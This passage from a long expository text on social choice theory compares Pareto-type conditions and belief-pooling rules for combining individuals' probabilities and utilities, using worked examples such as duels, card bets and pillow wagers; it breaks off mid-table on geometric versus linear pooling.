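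Gilboa and colleagues note that conditions from Harsanyi and Mongin can exclude negative weights. Pivato and Tchouante state one such condition, Dichotomous Pareto. It applies to pairs of acts with the same two possible outcomes, when everyone prefers the same outcome. If all the principals think one act is at least as good as the other, the group must think so too. Ann and Bob would both rather have a 75% chance of a prize than win it if the coin landed heads, so a group that gives heads a probability of 0.8 violates the condition. For people who maximise expected utility, Dichotomous Pareto holds exactly when the group's probability is a weighted average of theirs with no negative weights.

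Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, propose a single "belief-proof" Pareto condition for both beliefs and tastes. It limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that the condition is equivalent to using weighted averages, with no negative weights, for both beliefs and utilities.

Even then, some weights may be zero. A group that copies Dick in every respect satisfies the restricted rule, as does a group with Dick's beliefs and Jane's tastes. Gilboa and colleagues concede that their theorem does not exclude dictatorship. This weakens one of the claims they make for it. They worried that a governing party might feel excused from trying to represent everyone if fair aggregation were impossible. Their theorem removes that excuse, but a further condition is necessary to guarantee the minority any weight.

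A planner may also have reason to ignore most people's beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers a utilitarian planner who fears that individuals' beliefs are wrong and wants a policy robust to such errors. It concludes that this planner adopts one person's beliefs instead of averaging everyone's. Averaging becomes possible only if people have different tastes but share some beliefs.

The belief weights can also differ from the taste weights, which the full Pareto principle did not allow. For example, the group can give Dick three-quarters of the weight on beliefs, which makes the probability of E 0.15, and give Jane four-fifths of the weight on tastes, which makes r worth 0.34. This is useful when one principal knows more about the facts and another has more at stake.

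### Choosing the weights and the scales

The taste weights have no meaning until someone fixes the scales of the utilities. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, argues that a theory that lets the user choose the weights in every case is incomplete and sometimes rules out nothing. When there are at least as many people as outcomes, almost any utility function is a linear combination of theirs. Even if the group is just Dick and Jane, who value r at 0.1 and 0.4, it could value r at 0.9 by giving Dick a weight of −5/3 and Jane a weight of 8/3.

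Brandl's rule leaves no weights to choose. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, adds up the rescaled utilities, and gives everyone's beliefs equal weight. Economists call this way of combining utilities "relative utilitarianism". Gilboa and colleagues considered one fixed list of individual preferences, whereas Brandl asks for a procedure that handles every possible list and treats different lists consistently.

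Two of his six axioms are the most important. The first concerns a group that is indifferent between acts f and g, with a member who is indifferent between all acts. If that member comes to prefer f to g, and their new beliefs give each act the same outcome probabilities as the group's did, the group should now prefer f too. This is another form of the restricted Pareto rule, and it also applies only when the relevant probabilities agree.

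The second axiom lets the group take account of how much people gain or lose, and not just how they rank the acts. Suppose Ann's expected utilities for three acts are 1, 0 and $\alpha$, and Bob's are 0, 1 and $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the third act looks like an excellent compromise, and if $\alpha$ is close to 0, it looks like the worst choice. Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives would force the group to rank the acts the same way in both cases, because Ann's ranking is the same in both and so is Bob's. Brandl's weaker version requires the group's ranking to stay the same only when people change their minds about redundant acts. An act is redundant if the remaining set contains another that everyone considers equivalent to it.

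The other axioms are less controversial. They require that the group be indifferent between everything if everybody in it is, that no one can impose their beliefs on the others, that small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in the group's, and that everybody counts equally. With at least three people and four outcomes, only Brandl's rule satisfies all six axioms, leaving aside cases in which everyone's tastes are the same or exact opposites. If people need not count equally, each person has one positive weight for beliefs and another for tastes, and neither weight may depend on anyone's preferences.

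The rule ignores the beliefs of anyone who is indifferent between all outcomes. Such a person's choices reveal no probabilities, but ignoring their beliefs leaves a neutral expert with no influence on the group's estimate.

The equal scales are a bigger problem. Suppose a council is choosing a route for a road. One resident might lose her home, and another might have a slightly longer drive. If these are the worst outcomes on the list for each of them, the rule treats them as equally bad. Brandl accepts that equal scales make sense only if the list includes each person's best and worst possible outcomes. Giving the first resident more weight could correct for the difference, but that requires an ethical judgement that the axioms do not supply.

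Removing an option can also change the group's ranking of the others. Suppose Ann values three plans x, y and z at 1, 0.8 and 0, and Bob values them at 0.5, 1 and 0. Plan y beats x by 1.8 to 1.5 in total. If z is removed and each person's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Ann values x at 1 and y at 0, Bob values x at 0 and y at 1, and the two plans tie. Brandl acknowledges that his second axiom is less appealing when the set of outcomes changes.

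### Agreement by accident

The restricted rule applies when people agree on a probability, regardless of why they agree. But people may arrive at the same probability from different pieces of evidence, and that probability may be wrong given all the evidence combined. Mongin and Pivato call this "complementary ignorance" and illustrate it with a card from a shuffled deck that contains one joker.

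Suppose Ann and Bob will share any winnings equally. They can bet either that the card belongs to a suit or that it is the joker. Before they choose, Ann privately learns that the card is not black, and Bob privately learns that it is not red.

| | Red suit | Joker | Black suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ann, after learning it is not black | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
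| Bob, after learning it is not red | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Someone who knows both facts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ann and Bob agree that the card has a 96% chance of belonging to a suit, so both acts are lotteries in the sense of the theorem. Both prefer to bet on a suit, and the restricted rule, applied to preferences as well as to indifference, requires the group to do the same. But the card must be the joker, so they are certain to lose. Averaging their probabilities doesn't help, because the average also gives the joker only a 4% chance.

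The agreement may arise only after the private evidence arrives. In Pivato and Tchouante's example, two individuals and a social planner initially give an event probabilities of 1/8, 1/10 and 1/6. Each then learns something different, and all three revise their estimates to 1/4. The restricted rule now applies to bets on this event, although it did not before. Yet any two of them could prove that the event has happened by combining what they know.

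A defender of averaging might say that the group should average people's initial probabilities and then update on everything they have learned. In the card example, this correctly gives the joker a probability of 1. Mongin and Pivato answer that the averaging contributes nothing. Ann gives black no chance and Bob gives red no chance, so an observer who sees their revised probabilities can already work out that the card is the joker. Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner has to know people's beliefs in detail to apply the restricted rule. A planner who knows that much can also combine this kind of evidence.

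Another defence is that the rule was meant only for people's initial probabilities, before they receive any private evidence. Mongin and Pivato reply that the line between initial and revised beliefs is partly a convention, since the beliefs a person starts with today already include earlier evidence. The beliefs that matter for real policies nearly always reflect some past experience.

The objection is not a reason to return to the full Pareto principle, which also requires the group to bet on a suit. Mongin and Pivato show that several other weakened versions of the principle fail in the same way. Ann and Bob have the same tastes in this example, so conditions designed to detect conflicts between tastes and beliefs detect none.

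### Using only some agreed probabilities

Harsanyi's argument needs only some lotteries with agreed probabilities. Mongin and Pivato therefore divide uncertainty into two sources, such as the spin of a wheel and the direction of traffic over a new bridge. They apply the Pareto principle only to choices whose outcomes depend on the wheel once the traffic is known.

They also assume that the principals and the group have consistent preferences about each source, and that learning about one source does not change anyone's preferences over bets on the other. Finally, the group must respect unanimous preferences over final outcomes. It follows that everyone has the same probabilities $q$ for the wheel. Mongin and Pivato derive this agreement from the preferences and do not assume it. Each principal has their own probabilities for the traffic, and the group ranks acts by

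$$\sum_s\sum_o p(s)\,q(o)\sum_i r_i\,u_i(x_{iso}),$$

where $s$ is the traffic, $o$ is the result of the spin, $x_{iso}$ is what principal $i$ receives, and the weights $r_i$ are positive. The tastes combine as in Harsanyi's theorem. The group's probabilities for the traffic, $p$, need have no connection with anybody else's. If one adds the full Pareto principle to these conditions, all the principals must share the group's probabilities for the traffic as well, and the old impossibility returns.

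Pivato and Tchouante reach a similar result without assuming a wheel. They use the idea that people who disagree about a quantity can still almost agree on the probabilities of some events that depend on it. Henri Poincaré introduced this idea to explain why people can agree about roulette without knowing its exact mechanics, and the economist Mark Machina later named it "almost-objective uncertainty".

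Suppose next year's rainfall will be between zero and one metre. Ann thinks every amount is equally likely. Bob expects more rain, and his probability density is proportional to the amount. They consider whether a given decimal digit of the rainfall in metres will be between 0 and 4.

| Digit | Ann's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.4975 |

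The first digit is between 0 and 4 only if the rainfall is below half a metre, which Bob thinks unlikely. Later digits divide the range into thin, alternating strips, so his expectation of heavy rain hardly affects the probability he gives to a digit between 0 and 4. That probability approaches 0.5 as the digits go further out, as it does for anyone whose beliefs have a continuous density. Lotteries with other probabilities can be approximated by assigning different numbers of digits to different prizes. If digit 0 yields one prize, 1 and 2 a second, 3 to 5 a third and 6 to 9 a fourth, the chances approach 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

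Under their Pareto condition, if every principal prefers one such sequence of acts to another from some point on, the group must not have the opposite preference. If there are two lotteries that all the principals rank in the same order, the condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with no negative weights. The condition does not restrict the group's beliefs.

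Private evidence barely affects these bets. If Bob learns that the rainfall will exceed half a metre, he knows that the first digit is at least 5, but his probability for the third digit only moves from 0.4975 to about 0.4983. To apply this condition, a decision-maker also needs to know only that the principals' beliefs belong to a broad family, such as those with continuous densities, whereas finding lotteries for the restricted rule requires knowing exactly which probabilities they share.

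Pivato and Tchouante make a small change to the restricted rule, counting an event as agreed only if the group gives it the same probability as its members do. The group's utility must still be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but its probability no longer has to be a combination of theirs. The original theorem therefore tied the group's beliefs to its members' by requiring the group to respect their agreed probabilities even when it had reason to doubt them. The new version can still go wrong in the card example if the group, like Ann and Bob, gives the joker a probability of 0.04.

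### Should one rule settle both beliefs and values?

Pivato and Tchouante think it is an advantage that their main condition does not specify what the group should believe. They see no reason why one theorem should answer both that question, which is about evidence, and the ethical question of how to weigh people's interests. The best way to combine beliefs may depend on whether people have seen the same data or have different expertise, but neither affects how much their welfare should count.

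They propose Dichotomous Pareto as an optional second condition for beliefs. It also applies to principals who hold sets of probabilities, and then requires the group's set to lie within the range that the individual sets span. If Dick's probabilities for E again run from 0.05 to 0.2 and Jane's from 0.15 to 0.35, the group may use any set between 0.05 and 0.35, not just one within the overlap. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* describes a similar result by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon as a natural extension of the weighted average in Gilboa and colleagues' theorem.

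However, Dichotomous Pareto fails in the card example. The two bets have the same two outcomes, winning and losing, and Ann and Bob both prefer to bet on a suit, so the rule requires the group to prefer that bet too. Separating beliefs from values protects the rule for values from accidental agreement, but such agreement remains a problem for any rule that ties the group's beliefs to its members' probabilities.

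Mongin and Pivato's conditions allow the group's probabilities to differ from the principals' even when all the principals agree. If everyone thinks there is a 20% chance that most of the traffic will flow towards the mainland, the group may still put it at 90%. Mongin and Pivato describe their approach as an incomplete solution that at least avoids giving a wrong answer. But a decision-maker who has to choose a policy still needs a probability, and the restricted rule gives a reason to base it on what the principals believe.

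Brandl offers two replies in defence of rules like his. First, complementary ignorance disappears if people can exchange their private evidence and have a common interest in doing so. Ann and Bob share their winnings, so they have good reason to talk before they bet. Second, not all disagreement comes from private evidence. The duellists may each know how confident the other is and remain confident themselves.

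The first reply works only if people exchange the evidence itself. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, suggest that deliberation could partly replace a Pareto condition. In one version of their model, people meet repeatedly, and each replaces their probability with a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose one person starts at 0.25 and gives both opinions equal weight, while the other starts at 0.75 and gives their own opinion three-quarters of the weight. After one meeting they are at 0.5 and 0.625, and they eventually settle at about 0.58. But Ann and Bob both start by giving the joker 0.04, and they would stay there however often they averaged, unless one of them mentioned what they know about the colour of the card.

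An observer can reconstruct what Ann and Bob know because each of them has ruled something out completely. Most evidence is less decisive. Suppose two partners initially give a project a 50% chance of success. Each then consults an adviser who is right three times out of four, and is told that the project will succeed. Both partners now put the chance at 75%. If they consulted the same adviser, 75% is correct. If they consulted two advisers whose errors are independent, the odds of success are nine to one, or 90%. A stake that costs $80 and returns $100 on success has an expected loss of $5 in the first case and an expected gain of $10 in the second. The partners' probabilities are the same in both cases, so a decision-maker who applies the restricted rule has to ask where the 75% came from. Partners who share the profits will have little reason to hide the answer, but a partner who would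 gain from the other's mistake may have one.

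## Other tests for which shared preferences should count

The restricted rule applies only when people agree on exact probabilities, which they rarely do. For example, it doesn't apply to the start-up deal, even though the computer scientist and the investor would both want the deal whichever of their two estimates of success they used. Several economists have therefore proposed tests that accept some unanimous preferences even when beliefs differ.

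### No-betting Pareto

Gilboa and colleagues proposed no-betting Pareto in 2014. Under this test, a preference for one act over another counts if everyone affected by the choice holds it and there is a single probability distribution under which they would all still hold it. Nobody has to believe that distribution. The start-up deal passes because both sides would want it at any probability of success above about 18%.

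Dick and Jane's preference for f over g fails this test because no shared belief about E would lead both of them to prefer f. If both gave E the same probability $p$, Dick's gain from choosing f would be $0.02 - 0.15p$ and Jane's would be $0.15p - 0.04$. Dick would prefer f only if $p$ were below about 0.133, and Jane only if it were above about 0.267. Their gains add up to −0.02 whatever $p$ is, so they can't both be positive.

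The same reasoning works for any number of people and states. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the preferred act gives a higher weighted sum of utilities in at least one state. With equal weights on Dick and Jane, f gives a lower sum than g whether or not E happens, so no such belief exists.

The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state and an opponent picks a person. The player wins what that person gains from the preferred act in that state. A shared belief under which everyone expects to gain is a way of choosing states at random that gives the player a positive expected payoff, whoever the opponent picks. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a belief exists exactly when, for any probabilities the opponent might use to pick a person, some state gives the player a positive expected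 payoff. The opponent's probabilities are the weights in the theorem being proved.

The test gets its name from a result about bets, which Gilboa and colleagues define as transfers of money between people whose wealth did not previously depend on the state of the world. If nobody likes risk for its own sake, a bet always fails the test. To pass, it would have to raise everyone's expected wealth under a single shared belief, which is impossible because a bet leaves total wealth unchanged.

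Some other trades fail too. Suppose two equally risk-averse people have $200 between them. One has $120 if it rains and $80 if it stays dry, and the other has the reverse. A trade that changes these amounts to $110 and $90 passes, because if rain had an even chance, both would have the same expected wealth as before, with less risk. A trade that changes the original amounts to $130 and $70 fails. By agreeing to it, they also reveal that one thinks rain more likely than not and the other thinks it less likely. A bookmaker who saw this could wait until both had a safe $100, offer them a small bet on rain and keep a fee.

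Gilboa and colleagues prove that a trade fails exactly when a bookmaker who knows people's utilities, but not their beliefs, can learn enough from it to design a bet that at least two of them would accept. They would accept it from any risk-free starting position, provided the stake was small enough.

The decision-maker does not need to know anyone's beliefs to apply the test. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks two firms to name one belief under which both would gain from a deal. The regulator would set the utility functions in advance, perhaps choosing a more cautious one for a pension fund than for a hedge fund. The result can depend heavily on those functions. For example, in the contract where Ann pays Bob $32 for $100 if there is a flood, suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to Ann in a flood. Both then gain under any shared probability between about 19% and 32%, so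 the contract passes. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she gains only if the probability is above 32% and Bob gains only if it is below 32%, so the contract fails the test.

### A belief that nobody holds

The shared belief can conflict with something everyone believes. In an example from the same paper, Amy and Bruce can exchange an old act for a new one.

| State | Amy's probability | Bruce's probability | New act (Amy, Bruce) | Old act (Amy, Bruce) |
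|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |

Amy prefers the new act if state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce prefers it if state 2 is more likely than state 1. Both conditions hold if states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3, so the exchange passes the test. But any probabilities that meet both conditions make state 2 more likely than state 3, whereas Amy thinks the two are equally likely and Bruce thinks state 3 is more likely, so no weighted average of their beliefs would justify the exchange. Gilboa and colleagues reply that when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so it is hard to rule out that all of them are.

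This reply is less convincing in another of their examples. Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can invest them in a joint project. The project returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and 4 to each of them in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. The investment passes the test because each would expect 7/3 if the three states were equally likely, but this justification relies entirely on state 3, which both consider impossible.

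One could make any unanimous preference pass the test by adding a state in which the preferred option benefits everyone enough. Suppose the duel might also end with both men missing and becoming lifelong friends, which each would value at 100. If this had a 2% chance and the men were otherwise equally matched, each would expect 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 2 = 0.04 from the duel. The duel would then pass, even if neither man thought that ending was possible. Gilboa and colleagues accept that anyone using their test must choose carefully which states to include.

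The test cannot supply a full ranking either, because when a unanimous preference fails the test, the opposite preference, which nobody holds, gains no support. Gilboa and colleagues designed the test for trades and other decisions that people make for themselves. For decisions that a country has to make as a whole, they point to the restricted rule.

Its verdicts may even be inconsistent with one another. Suppose two people are considering two projects, and one gives E a probability of 2/3 while the other gives it 1/3. The table shows what each person gains or loses.

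| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 5 and 5 | −9 and −2 |
| Project B | −2 and −9 | 5 and 5 |
| Both projects | 3 and −4 | −4 and 3 |

Each person expects to gain 1/3 from each project. Project A passes because both people would gain if E were certain, and project B passes because both would gain if E were impossible. But together the projects lose the two people a total of 1 whether or not E happens. The first person wants the combination only if the probability of E is above 4/7, and the second only if it is below 3/7. A decision-maker would therefore approve both projects when testing them one at a time, but not when testing them together.

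### Every belief in a range

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the act under each person's beliefs. The start-up deal still passes, since both sides want it at both 90% and 30%. Amy and Bruce's exchange fails, because Amy would reject it if she had Bruce's beliefs. An act that passes must also be better for everyone under any weighted average of the beliefs, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

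Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, use the same range of beliefs but drop the requirement that people prefer the act. They illustrate their approach with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow's filling was natural down or artificial. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that it was down, while Bob put the chance at 10%. The loser would pay the winner $100. They could settle the question only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each therefore expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35.

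Whoever is right, the two men together lose $50. If a planner weights them equally and measures their utility in money, not betting has the higher expected total under every weighted average of their beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues call such an option belief-neutral superior. They also define a version without weights, in which an allocation is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every belief in the range, some feasible alternative makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may vary with the belief. Under Joe's belief, the bet transfers an average of $80 from Bob to him and ruins a pillow, so both would be better off if Bob just paid Joe $80 and they kept the pillow. Under Bob's belief, Joe would pay Bob the $80 instead.

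No-betting Pareto does not endorse the bet, whereas the belief-neutral test ranks it below the status quo. The belief-neutral test also ranks g above f for Dick and Jane if Dick's weight is between 1/6 and 5/6.

Brunnermeier and colleagues justify overruling people in this way by assuming that the planner knows some of the beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. They concede that the two men might have enjoyed the bet enough to justify ruining a pillow, and suggest asking them. They also limit the test to conflicts between people, so it can't be used to fault someone who puts all her savings into one company's shares, or to detect a mistake that everybody makes.

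The belief-neutral test often gives no answer. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the pillow is poisonous, while Joe is 90% sure that it is harmless cotton. Removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society, and destroying a harmless one would cost $50. The bet is worthwhile if the chance of poison is above one third, so it is worthwhile under Bob's belief but not under Joe's. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene.

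A planner can settle more questions by narrowing the range of beliefs the test considers. Suppose motorists agree on the average accident rate, but each expects accidents to happen to other people. If the planner considers only beliefs that match the agreed average, the test can support a seat-belt law without any information about who will crash. A planner with reason to doubt everyone's beliefs can widen the range, but this will leave more questions unanswered.

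### Choosing a voting rule

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* applies a similar idea to voting rather than markets. A voting rule is robust if, under every belief the planner considers possible, at least one voter has more than an even chance of getting the result they want. Otherwise, under some such belief, the inverse rule, which always gives the opposite result, would be at least as good for everyone. If the planner considers all weighted averages of the voters' beliefs, and the only alternative to a rule is its inverse, the rule is robust exactly when it is belief-neutral efficient.

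In the paper's example, supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule because each camp expects to win more than two-thirds of the votes. Their agreement fails no-betting Pareto if the alternative is a coin toss. Supporters prefer the vote only if the amendment has more than an even chance of passing, and opponents only if it has less, so no single probability would lead both to prefer the vote.

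The rule is nevertheless robust under the two camps' beliefs. With nine voters, the supporters expect at least seven votes in favour, and the opponents expect at least seven against. The rule would satisfy at least seven people in either case, so the average voter has a good chance of getting what they want under both beliefs and any mixture of them. This is a reason to adopt the rule whichever camp is right.

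It depends on at least one of them being right. If five voters want the amendment and four do not, the two-thirds rule blocks it and satisfies only four, while a simple majority rule satisfies five. When the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only rule that treats everyone alike and is robust under every possible belief.

The range of beliefs has to be common to all voters. If we instead calculated each voter's chance from that voter's own beliefs, and required that at least one voter have a good chance whatever those beliefs were, only dictatorship would qualify. Under any other rule, each voter can lose in some circumstances, and each might be certain that the circumstances in which they lose will arise.

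### Keeping the probabilities that everyone accepts

*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) tightens no-betting Pareto by requiring the shared belief to match the principals' probability for every event on which they all agree. In Qu's version of the pillow bet, Alice and Bob think there is a 10% chance that their $90 pillow is a limited edition filled with goose down. They can check this without damaging it. If it is, they will resell it for $150 and share the profit. Otherwise, they will cut it open, and the loser will pay the winner $10 and bear the whole cost of the pillow.

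| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 0.1 | 0.1 | $30 | $30 |
| Ordinary feather | 0.1 | 0.8 | −$100 | $10 |
| Polyester | 0.8 | 0.1 | $10 | −$100 |

Both expect to gain $1. The bet passes no-betting Pareto, because both would also gain if goose down had a probability of 0.7, feather 0.2 and polyester 0.1. It fails Qu's test, which fixes the probability of goose down at 0.1, because at that probability they would together lose $75 on average. The restriction also solves the problem of added states. If both duellists consider it impossible that they will become friends, no one can use that outcome to justify the duel.

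Qu respects agreed probabilities because paternalists usually defend intervention by pointing to conflicts between beliefs, and there is no conflict over these probabilities. His test requires the decision-maker to know the principals' beliefs as well as their utilities, which he admits is difficult.

A tiny disagreement can also change the test's result. Suppose Bob's probability for goose down were 0.11 instead of 0.1, and his probability for polyester were 0.09. He and Alice would no longer agree exactly on any of the fillings, so the test would allow any shared belief, including a probability of 0.7 for goose down, and the bet would pass. Gayer and colleagues' test avoids this because every weighted average of the two beliefs would still give goose down a probability between 0.1 and 0.11.

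### Unanimity and state-by-state dominance

A decision-maker can also check the outcomes without imagining a shared belief. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) requires society to follow a unanimous preference only if society also considers the preferred act at least as good in every state. The duel does not meet this condition, because a society that gives both duelists equal weight is worse off whoever wins.

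They do not think society should always follow the state-by-state comparison when it conflicts with unanimity. In their other example, a father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study, up to a PhD, for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child values a year of university at 1 and puts their own chance of winning at one third. Each therefore expects 8/3 years from the contest and prefers the certain three. But the contest provides eight years in total instead of six, whoever wins, so state-by-state dominance favours it even though both children oppose it.

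Together with some standard conditions, Ceron and Vergopoulos' requirement implies that society scores an act $f$ by

$$V(f) = \gamma\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{E}_i[u_i(f)] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{E}_0[u_0(f)].$$

The first part is a weighted average of people's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs, with weights $a_i$ that add up to one. The second part is an expected utility based on society's own beliefs and tastes. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how far society defers to people's own expectations. If $\gamma$ is positive, society's tastes must be an average of individual tastes with the same weights $a_i$.

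With equal weights, the duel scores $0.1\gamma - 2(1-\gamma)$, so society rejects it if $\gamma$ is below 20/21. Society prefers the two shorter degrees if $\gamma$ is above 3/4. If $\gamma$ is between 3/4 and 20/21, society therefore opposes the duel and still respects the children's wishes. For Dick and Jane, f beats g by 0.005 in the first part of the formula and loses by 0.01 in the second, so society prefers f only if $\gamma$ is above 2/3.

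The conditions don't determine $\gamma$, so someone has to choose it. If people's tastes are diverse and their beliefs differ, an intermediate value also means that society will sometimes overrule unanimity and sometimes choose an act that it considers worse in every state. The education example may not be a good enough reason to accept this. Two shorter degrees could seem better simply because they are fairer, or because the first years at university are worth more than the last. If $n$ years were worth $\sqrt{n}$, for instance, the two degrees would be worth about 3.5 in total and the PhD about 2.8, and there would be no conflict.

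### Do the tests treat similar cases alike?

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that a regulator cannot reject bets consistently. They propose three conditions:

- The regulator approves any trade that everyone involved wants if they all have the same beliefs.
- If it approves several unrelated trades, each among people with the same beliefs, it also approves them as a package.
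- If it approves a package of two unrelated trades, it also approves each trade alone.

Only a regulator who approves every trade that all the parties want can meet these conditions. Crès and Tvede show why by adding two risk-averse people to the bet on the price of oil between an optimist, who expects a high price, and a pessimist, who does not. Cai shares the optimist's belief and has $2 if the price is high and 10 cents if it is not. Djal shares the pessimist's belief and has the reverse. Cai insures herself by trading with the optimist, and Djal does the same with the pessimist. Each pair agrees about the odds, so the regulator approves each trade and then the two as a package.

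But the package can also be split into two trades, one in which Cai and Djal insure each other and one in which the optimist and pessimist bet against each other, because everyone would end up with the same money. The regulator therefore has to approve the bet on its own.

No-betting Pareto and the test from Gayer and colleagues avoid this conclusion by rejecting the package, although they accept the trades with Cai and Djal when each is considered on its own. This looks inconsistent for a regulator who reviews one trade at a time, but a decision-maker who acts for all four people has a good reason for it, because Cai and Djal can insure each other without the optimist or the pessimist taking any risk. Crès and Tvede find that belief-neutral efficiency violates at least two of their conditions.

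None of the tests based on people's beliefs can detect accidental agreement, so Ann and Bob's bet on a suit in the card example passes all of them. Ceron and Vergopoulos' condition does not require the bet, because betting on a suit is the worse choice if the card is the joker. Similarly, it does not require the start-up deal, which loses money if the company fails. The condition leaves most risky choices to society's own beliefs and the value of $\gamma$.

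In the table below, "follow" means the group must share the unanimous preference, "open" means the test does not settle the matter, and "reverse" means the group should prefer the other option. The belief-neutral and state-by-state tests use equal weights, and they measure utility in money where the outcomes are sums of money.

| Test | Dick and Jane: f over g | Duel | Start-up deal | Amy and Bruce's exchange | Alice and Bob's pillow bet | Betting on a suit |
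|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Pareto | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Follow |
| No-betting Pareto | Open | Open | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow |
| Preferred under each person's beliefs | Open | Open | Follow | Open | Open | Follow |
| Belief-neutral superiority | Reverse | Reverse | Follow | Reverse | Reverse | Follow |
| Belief-consistent Pareto | Open | Open | Follow | Follow | Open | Follow |
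| Unanimity with state-by-state dominance | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

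## Forming the group's probabilities

A decision-maker who has given up the full Pareto principle still has to decide how likely each state is. Dick gives E a probability of 0.1 and Jane gives it 0.3. The group could use a probability between theirs, a range of probabilities, or an estimate that the decision-maker reaches independently. The choice affects what the group does now and how it responds to new observations.

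### Linear pooling

Linear pooling gives each event a weighted average of the principals' probabilities, with no negative weights. The theorem on the restricted Pareto rule supports this method if a further condition excludes negative weights. Linear pooling also follows from the principle that if everyone thinks one event is more likely than another, the group should think so too. Mongin notes that in Savage's framework, a group satisfies this principle exactly when it uses linear pooling.

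He nevertheless rejects the principle because of the following example. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. An observer asks each of them for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a black ball answers 0.9, because the total is even if the other person also drew black. Someone who drew a white ball answers 0.1, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white.

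If both answer 0.1, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number of white balls is certainly even. But linear pooling gives 0.1 whatever the weights.

The same thing happens with less artificial evidence. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and two doctors each run a different test that is ten times as likely to be positive if the patient has it. Each doctor sees one positive result and puts the probability of disease at about 9%. If the tests' errors are independent, the two results together raise that probability to about 50%, but the average of the doctors' estimates is still 9%. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) observe that people often miss this, and show that replacing correct Bayesian reasoning with common ways of combining signals has dramatic effects in models of opinion formation and voting.

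Sharing information can remove the problem. If the two people at the urn tell each other their answers, each can work out that the other drew white. Both then revise their probability from 0.1 to 1, so the average is also 1. In more complicated cases, each person may learn something new from the other's revised answer and revise again. Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of rounds of sharing is always enough. He relates this to a theorem Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start with the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the revised probabilities must be equal.

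Aumann's theorem does not guarantee that these equal probabilities are right, as Ann and Bob's agreement about the joker showed. It also doesn't apply to people who start with different probabilities, who may share all their evidence and still disagree, as the duellists might. Linear pooling is easier to defend in that case, because none of the disagreement comes from private evidence.

### Geometric pooling

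Linear pooling has another problem, which arises even when everyone sees the same evidence. Suppose Dick and Jane both observe a signal that is four times as likely if E happens as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds on E by four, so Dick's rise from 1:9 to 4:9 and Jane's from 3:7 to 12:7.

| | Probability of E before the signal | Probability of E after the signal |
|---|---|---|
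| Dick | 0.1 | 0.308 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.632 |
| Group that averages their updated beliefs | 0.2 | 0.470 |
| Group that updates its original average | 0.2 | 0.500 |
| Group that uses geometric pooling, in either order | 0.179 | 0.466 |

With linear pooling, the result depends on whether the group averages before or after the signal. Geometric pooling avoids this by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. For each state $s$,

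$$p_0(s) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(s)^{w_i}}{\sum_t \prod_i p_i(t)^{w_i}},$$

where the weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to one. The denominator makes the group's probabilities add up to one. With two states and equal weights, the group's odds are the square root of the product of Dick's odds and Jane's. Since the signal multiplies both people's odds by four, it also multiplies the group's odds by four, and the order makes no difference.

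A difference as small as 0.03 can reverse a decision. Dietrich (2021) shows this in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with a new version of the duel, in which the second man does not mind dying. With equal weights, the group values a win by the first man at 0.5, a win by the second at −2, and no duel at 0. It therefore favours the duel only if the first man's chance of winning is above 0.8. The first man wins if he is stronger, unless the second man has a better weapon.

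| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Linear pooling | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
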